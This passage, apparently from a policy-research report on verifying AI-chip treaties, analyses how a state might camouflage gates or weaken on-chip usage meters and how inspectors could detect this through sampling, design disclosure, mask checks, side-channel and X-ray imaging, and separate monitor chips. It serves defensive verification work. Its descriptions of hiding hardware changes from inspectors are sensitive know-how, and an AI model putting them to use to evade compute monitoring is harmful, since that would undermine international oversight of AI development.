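A violator with a camouflaged chip has to produce two designs, the real one and the declared one. Even one design takes a lot of computing. Baker and colleagues cite an Amazon estimate that modern design software uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores on a single design. The violator also has to repeat much of this work for each new chip generation.

Camouflaging every multiply-accumulate unit would also be difficult to manufacture. If each unit has 3,000 gates, 278,000 units have about 830 million. If camouflage made one gate in a billion fail, more than half of the chips would have at least one faulty gate in these units. Spare units would keep many of those chips usable, but the special contacts or doping would still have to be extremely reliable. By contrast, camouflaging ten gates in a usage meter would not noticeably reduce the number of working chips.

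The violator must also decide how many chips to alter. If the violator alters every chip, any chip the inspectors choose will contain the change, although they may not recognise it. If the violator alters only some chips, a small sample may miss them all, but the factory needs at least one different mask and a way to keep the two kinds of chip apart.

Each additional person who knows about the scheme might report it. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Suppose each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting the scheme in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is 18% with 20 people and over 99% with 500. Changing a few gates in a monitoring feature might involve only a small team, but disguising a whole accelerator would probably involve many more people, including the programmers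 who have to know what the chip really does.

Wasil and colleagues expect violators to respond by keeping their organisations small, and say a state might stop employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular face-to-face interviews. Large rewards could also help. After Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement in 2016, the US financial regulator's programme awarded $83 million to three people who reported the firm's misconduct.

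Disguising a chip is also much less useful if the chip has to behave as declared whenever anyone is watching. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors monitor declared facilities continuously, which would leave a violator few chances to use hidden processing power there. The violator could move the chips to a secret site, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s. Hidden performance is therefore most useful in smaller groups of chips outside monitored facilities.

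A weakened usage meter would be useful to a violator inside a monitored facility, where inspectors rely on the meter. It would be less useful if inspectors also had independent measurements. Baker and colleagues recommend combining on-chip features with devices that record network traffic and power use, so a violator who tampered with the meter would still have to explain the electricity the chip used.

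## Which inspection rules and tests would make camouflage easier to detect?

An inspectorate can improve its chances of catching an altered chip by opening more chips or by examining each one better. Detecting camouflage mostly requires better examination, because inspectors who miss it under the microscope on one chip will usually miss it on the others too.

### How many chips to open

A die is a single bare chip, cut from the silicon wafer on which manufacturers make many at once. Suppose a state has altered a share q of its dies, and imaging recognises an altered die with probability d. If inspectors open n dies at random, their chance of catching at least one altered die is:

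P = 1 − (1 − qd)^n

| Share of dies altered (q) | Chance of recognising an altered die (d) | Dies needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 1 | 22 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 45 |
| 1% | 1 | 230 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 460 |
| Any | 0 | No number is enough |

The rows with d = 0.5 assume that each die gives the inspectors an independent chance to detect a change. This is reasonable if they miss changes because of dust or a blurred image, which will affect different places on different dies, but not if they miss them because two cells look the same. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method can't see a particular change, their chance of detecting it is at most 50%, however many dies they open.

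Most camouflage is in the masks. A change to the masks affects every die that the foundry makes from them, so q is 100% for that group and inspecting one die reveals as much as inspecting a hundred. An AI chip of 800 square millimetres nearly fills the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so its masks hold only one copy of the design. Masks for smaller chips hold several copies, and a cheater could alter just one copy, so inspectors would need a die from each position on the mask.

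### Where the estimate of 580,000 comes from

These numbers are tiny compared with the 58,000 to 580,000 examinations a year that Baker calculated. His formula is the same one rearranged, with d set to 1:

n = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of detection, M is the number of altered chips that would amount to a serious violation, and N is the number of chips in the world. With p = 0.9, M = 10,000 and N = 2.5 billion, one chip in 250,000 is altered, and inspectors would need to sample about 576,000 chips (n). With M = 100,000, n falls to about 58,000. These samples are large because Baker chose a number of chips far above current production and assumed that inspectors would sample from all of them without knowing where to look.

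Baker also had a different kind of inspection in mind, in which inspectors check chips in place at data centres. He considered the workload manageable because nuclear inspectors, by his rough estimate, examine 140,000 items a year.

Destructive analysis would be far too slow to examine tens of thousands of chips a year. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test by Puschner and colleagues, one microscope would need about 3.4 years to photograph a large AI chip. Examining 22 chips a year would take 75 microscopes running around the clock, examining 58,000 would take about 200,000, and examining 580,000 would take about 2 million.

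Inspectors can use checks in place to look for chips that someone has swapped or modified after manufacture, which may be rare and scattered. They can use microscopes to look for changes in the design, which are the same across a whole production run. A state could try to make design changes rare too, by making a small run from a second set of masks. If each wafer yields 60 working chips, 10,000 altered chips take fewer than 170 wafers. If those chips were mixed into a total of 4 million, inspectors would need to open about 920 randomly chosen dies to have a good chance of finding one. If they knew which masks each wafer had passed through, they could instead open one die per set of masks, or 20 dies for 20 sets.

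### A library without look-alikes

The easiest way to raise d is to remove some of the ambiguity before anyone makes a chip. A treaty could require each maker to hand over the layout file and cell library drawings in advance, so that inspectors could work out which cells they would confuse. Dorschel and colleagues point out that their comparison works equally well on contact positions taken from a library's drawings, without opening a chip, and that each library needs only one analysis.

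When two cell types look alike, software can only flag every copy or accept every copy. Leaving those cells out of the design avoids this problem, and Dorschel and colleagues found that the overhead was negligible in the one processor where they tried it. They also want foundries to guarantee, as a design rule, that no two cell types share a contact pattern. A stricter rule would set a minimum difference between patterns, so that cheaper and less precise imaging would be enough, but designers would have fewer ways to draw a cell.

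Other researchers have proposed adding features that make chips easier to inspect. Dorschel and colleagues cite two such proposals. One adds tiny metal structures that make each type of cell distinct under near-infrared light, which passes through silicon. The other places specially protected training cells on the chip, so that recognition software can learn from the chip itself. A treaty could adapt this second idea by requiring a strip of real and deliberately broken contacts on every die. Inspectors would then know how each kind looks under their own microscope, in that chip's materials. They would have to cut into a few of the contacts to check that they were real or broken as labeled.

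A state could still build a covert gate that imitates a permitted cell. To address that, the treaty would need a second rule banning dummy contacts, dummy vias and other camouflage in the parts of the chip that matter to the treaty, such as a usage meter or a key generator. The ban would make a dummy contact easier to act on, though no easier to see. A single clear cross-section of a deliberate break would be evidence of a violation, whereas without the ban a state could describe the broken contact as ordinary protection against copying.

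### Honest users of camouflage

Companies have legitimate reasons to object to both rules. They have used camouflage for decades, and a maker of AI chips might want it too. Cell libraries are also trade secrets, and they often belong to the foundry rather than the company that designed the chip.

The objection is strong against a ban that covers the whole chip but much weaker against one that covers only a few blocks. A usage meter built to satisfy a treaty contains little worth stealing, and its design could be public. The ban would also have to cover the wires that connect the meter to everything else, because a dummy via just outside the meter could disconnect it. The maker could still camouflage its multipliers, but inspectors would then have to verify them some other way.

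A foundry could also disclose only part of its library. To search for look-alikes by contact pattern, inspectors need only each cell's width, function and contact positions. To settle a particular doubt, they could study the complete drawings at the foundry, on computers that never leave the building. This would protect most of the secrets, but it would slow the work and give an uncooperative state an excuse for delay.

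The layout file can stay secret until inspectors need it. Before production, the maker would deposit a cryptographic hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file. When the inspectors pick a chip, the maker would hand over the file, and the inspectors would check that its hash matches the deposited one. The state then couldn't adjust the declaration to fit the chip the inspectors chose.

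### Masks and process records

Masks may be the best place to look for changes that are nearly invisible on a finished chip. In planar transistors, a swap between p-type and n-type doping hardly shows in the silicon, but it shows up on the mask as an opening in the wrong place. Mask patterns are usually four times larger than the patterns on the chip, and mask makers already check their masks against the design data for defects.

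For the finest layers, engineers distort the mask shapes to correct for the way light spreads, so the mask does not exactly match the layout. Foundries also generate some masks by combining several layers of the design file. To compare the masks with the layout, inspectors would need the foundry's rules for both steps.

Process records could also reveal camouflage. Covert gates need three extra masks, so a run with extra masks or doping steps would need an explanation. To protect an honest designer from an intruder, Dorschel and colleagues recommend that foundries authenticate the design files they receive, restrict access to them and log every change. Logs are less useful against a state that controls the foundry, because the state can forge them or hide a second set of masks.

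But forged records also have to agree with other evidence. Baker suggests measuring production with instruments on chip-making machines, checking purchases of materials, and continuously monitoring what enters and leaves a factory. Inspectors could compare these figures with the number of wafers on which each declared mask was used. Scher and Thiergart add that interviews and whistleblower programmes can test claims about chip production. An engineer who ran an undeclared doping step would know about it even if it was missing from the log.

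### Testing a chip before opening it

Inspectors should run each sampled chip before they destroy it. They would choose the inputs after selecting the chip and compare its outputs with a simulation of the declared layout. Because they would test and image the same chip, the state couldn't supply one version for testing and another for the microscope. This would quickly expose a chip whose main function differs from the declared one, but it would not find a trigger that responds only to one rare input pattern.

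Side-channel tests, which measure power and timing, may reveal a change that leaves the outputs correct. Logic draws current when it switches, and a gate that does something different usually draws a different amount. According to Becker and colleagues, comparing power can detect changes no smaller than about 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 of the surrounding circuit. On a chip with a billion gates, a change of fewer than 100,000 to a million gates could therefore escape detection. An inspector who could run a single block of 15,000 gates while the rest of the chip stood idle might detect a change of about 2 to 15 gates, although current leaking from the idle parts would make this harder.

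An inspector can measure the delay of a path through the logic by raising the clock speed until the path starts to give wrong answers. Suppose the delay should be 500 picoseconds, and ordinary variation between chips shifts it by about 25. If a swapped cell added 5 picoseconds, the difference would be too small to distinguish from this variation on one chip. The average over 100 chips would vary by only about 2.5 picoseconds, so the added delay might be detectable. But the inspector would need to know the correct delay to within 1%, and simulations may not be that accurate. Comparing copies of the same block on one chip requires no predicted delay, but it doesn't help if the state has altered every copy.

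Electrical and power tests leave the chip intact, so inspectors can apply them to far more chips than they could open. The evidence that they detect camouflage is thin, though. Dorschel and colleagues call them promising additions to imaging, but they tried none and expect the look-alike swaps they studied to be very hard to detect this way.

Dopant imaging is better supported, at least on older chips. Sugawara and colleagues found that it needs extra images, which would be unreasonable for a billion gates but not for a key generator. About 1,200 images would cover 15,000 gates. Inspectors could check every treaty-relevant block this way, plus some random patches elsewhere, so that the state could not assume the rest of the chip would go unexamined.

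### X-rays

Ptychography, the sharpest X-ray method, uses no lens and can map a chip's wiring at a resolution of 4 nanometres. *New X-ray world record*, from the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, describes how researchers there move the sample through a beam in small, overlapping steps and record how the X-rays scatter at each one. A computer works out the image that would produce all of those patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a 3D picture. *BeST* (2026), a paper on reconstructing such pictures, used part of a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, thinned from the back, and recorded 2,116 scattering patterns at every angle.

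The Swiss team had reached a resolution of only 15 nanometres in 2017. However, the sample for its 4-nanometre image was less than 5 micrometres across, and the team had to cut it out of the chip with an ion beam. A related method, laminography, can scan part of a flat chip without cutting it out. The team used it on a 16-nanometre FinFET chip and achieved a resolution of 18.9 nanometres over a circle 40 micrometres wide in about two days.

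At those speeds, neither method could cover an AI chip. Scanning 800 square millimetres by laminography would take about 3,500 years. Ptychography at 4 nanometres would take more than 4,000 years, even at the one hour per sample that Fattaruso reports as a theoretical possibility. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, accept that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. They plan to speed them up by making use of chips' regular layers. An inspector with a declared layout would know much more about what to expect and might need even fewer measurements.

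Small blocks look far more practical. The Paul Scherrer Institute says advanced chips hold more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, a block of 15,000 four-transistor gates covers about 600 square micrometres, less than half the area of one laminography scan. Imaging the block at 4-nanometre resolution would require about 30 samples. That would take roughly 50 days at the original 40 hours per sample, or a little over a day at one hour per sample. Cutting out the samples would destroy some material between them, so inspectors would need more than one die to see the whole block.

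X-rays would be most useful for checking wires and vias. A resolution of 4 nanometres should in principle be enough to show a 17-nanometre insulating layer like the one in Farheen and colleagues' dummy contacts, but 18.9 nanometres probably would not be. Nobody appears to have tried either. X-rays would probably not reveal doping, because the impurity atoms are too few to change the density of silicon much.

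Few countries have the particle accelerators that produce the best X-rays, but *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument that can resolve features of 160 nanometres. Commercial tools typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. The new detector is much faster than the team's previous one, which took about 240 hours to scan the same region. A resolution of 160 nanometres is far too coarse for an AI chip's transistors, but the instrument could check the thick upper wiring and the connections in the package, which might reveal an undeclared link to another chip.

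### Simpler electronics

Arms-control researchers have faced a similar problem with electronics since the late 1980s. An inspector can confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. Researchers have proposed solving this with an information barrier, a device that takes the measurements and displays only pass or fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it contains no hidden switch that lets the host produce a false pass.

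In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) report that thirty years of research had produced no system that satisfied both sides. Designers praised simplicity but kept choosing complicated parts, and one American system ran on Windows XP.

In response, they built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, in an Apple IIe computer. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have reconstructed its full circuit from photographs. Its age is a further safeguard, because nobody in the 1970s could have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection system that did not yet exist.

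The old computer was fast enough. It recorded 262,144 radiation events in two to three minutes, sorted them into 12 energy ranges and compared the result with a stored template, using a standard statistical test:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the object's count in each range and Tᵢ is the template's. A large total means that the two differ. The data were about as good as those from a modern detector system. The prototype did not completely remove the problem of trust, because it needed two new circuit cards, one of which contained a commercial high-voltage module. Kütt and Glaser published the designs and say that simple parts could replace the module.

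A treaty should move the monitoring off the AI chip and onto a separate one that inspectors can check completely. The separate chip doesn't have to train AI models, so it could be as simple as a 1970s processor. Scher and Thiergart describe a proposal called FlexHEG, in which a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors an AI chip and can restrict what it connects to. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and would fit existing chips.

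The published methods would suit such a monitor much better than they suit an AI chip if it were small and made with an old process. Sugawara and colleagues' dopant imaging worked on a 180-nanometre chip, and a monitor with 100,000 gates would need about 8,000 images at their higher magnification. Puschner and colleagues' inspectors found every change on chips from 90 down to 40 nanometres.

Chips made on an old process are slow, so a monitor that has to encrypt or inspect fast traffic may need a newer process. A separate monitor can also detect only what passes through it or what it can measure from outside, such as power use, so inspectors would still have to confirm that the AI chip has no other way to communicate. They can do part of that by examining the circuit board and its cables.

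### When an image does not match

Any large inspection will produce mismatches, and most will come from dust, damage or software errors. At the error rate of the 28-nanometre test, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms. Inspectors can discard nearly all of them by checking the same places on a second die from the same masks, because a change in the masks would appear on both dies, while dust falls at random. If the errors are independent, only about 60 cells would raise a false alarm on both dies, and probably none of those would do so on a third.

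Some errors will repeat, because a certain type of cell may photograph badly everywhere or polishing may always damage the same corner. The inspectors should compare each remaining suspect with other copies of the same cell on the chip, and then examine it with a different instrument, for example by cutting through a suspect contact with an ion beam. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Uncover “Mouse Bite” Defects Inside Computer Chips* reports that Cornell researchers working with TSMC used electron microscopy to see individual atomic-scale defects in transistor channels, which may be only 15 to 18 atoms wide. Such methods are too slow for finding suspects but suit a final check.

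Electrical testing is also much more powerful when the inspector has a specific suspicion to check. If an image suggests that an XOR gate is actually an XNOR gate, a solver can look for an input that would make the two versions produce different outputs. The inspector can then try that input on an intact chip, and this one test may be enough. If no input the inspector can apply would distinguish the two versions, the inspector has to rely on the physical evidence.

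Some real mismatches are innocent. For example, the maker may have made a late fix to the wiring and then handed over the previous version of the file. The deposited fingerprint would show which version the maker had declared. A change log would support the explanation only if it existed before the inspection.

The two sides would also need physical evidence that both accept. Delayering destroys the chip, so inspectors should take several dies from each production run at the start, and both sides should seal the spares. If the state disputes a finding, a joint team or a third laboratory can then delayer a spare and look at the same spot. Without sealed spares, the state could blame the finding on the inspectors' polishing, and the layer needed to check that claim would already be gone.
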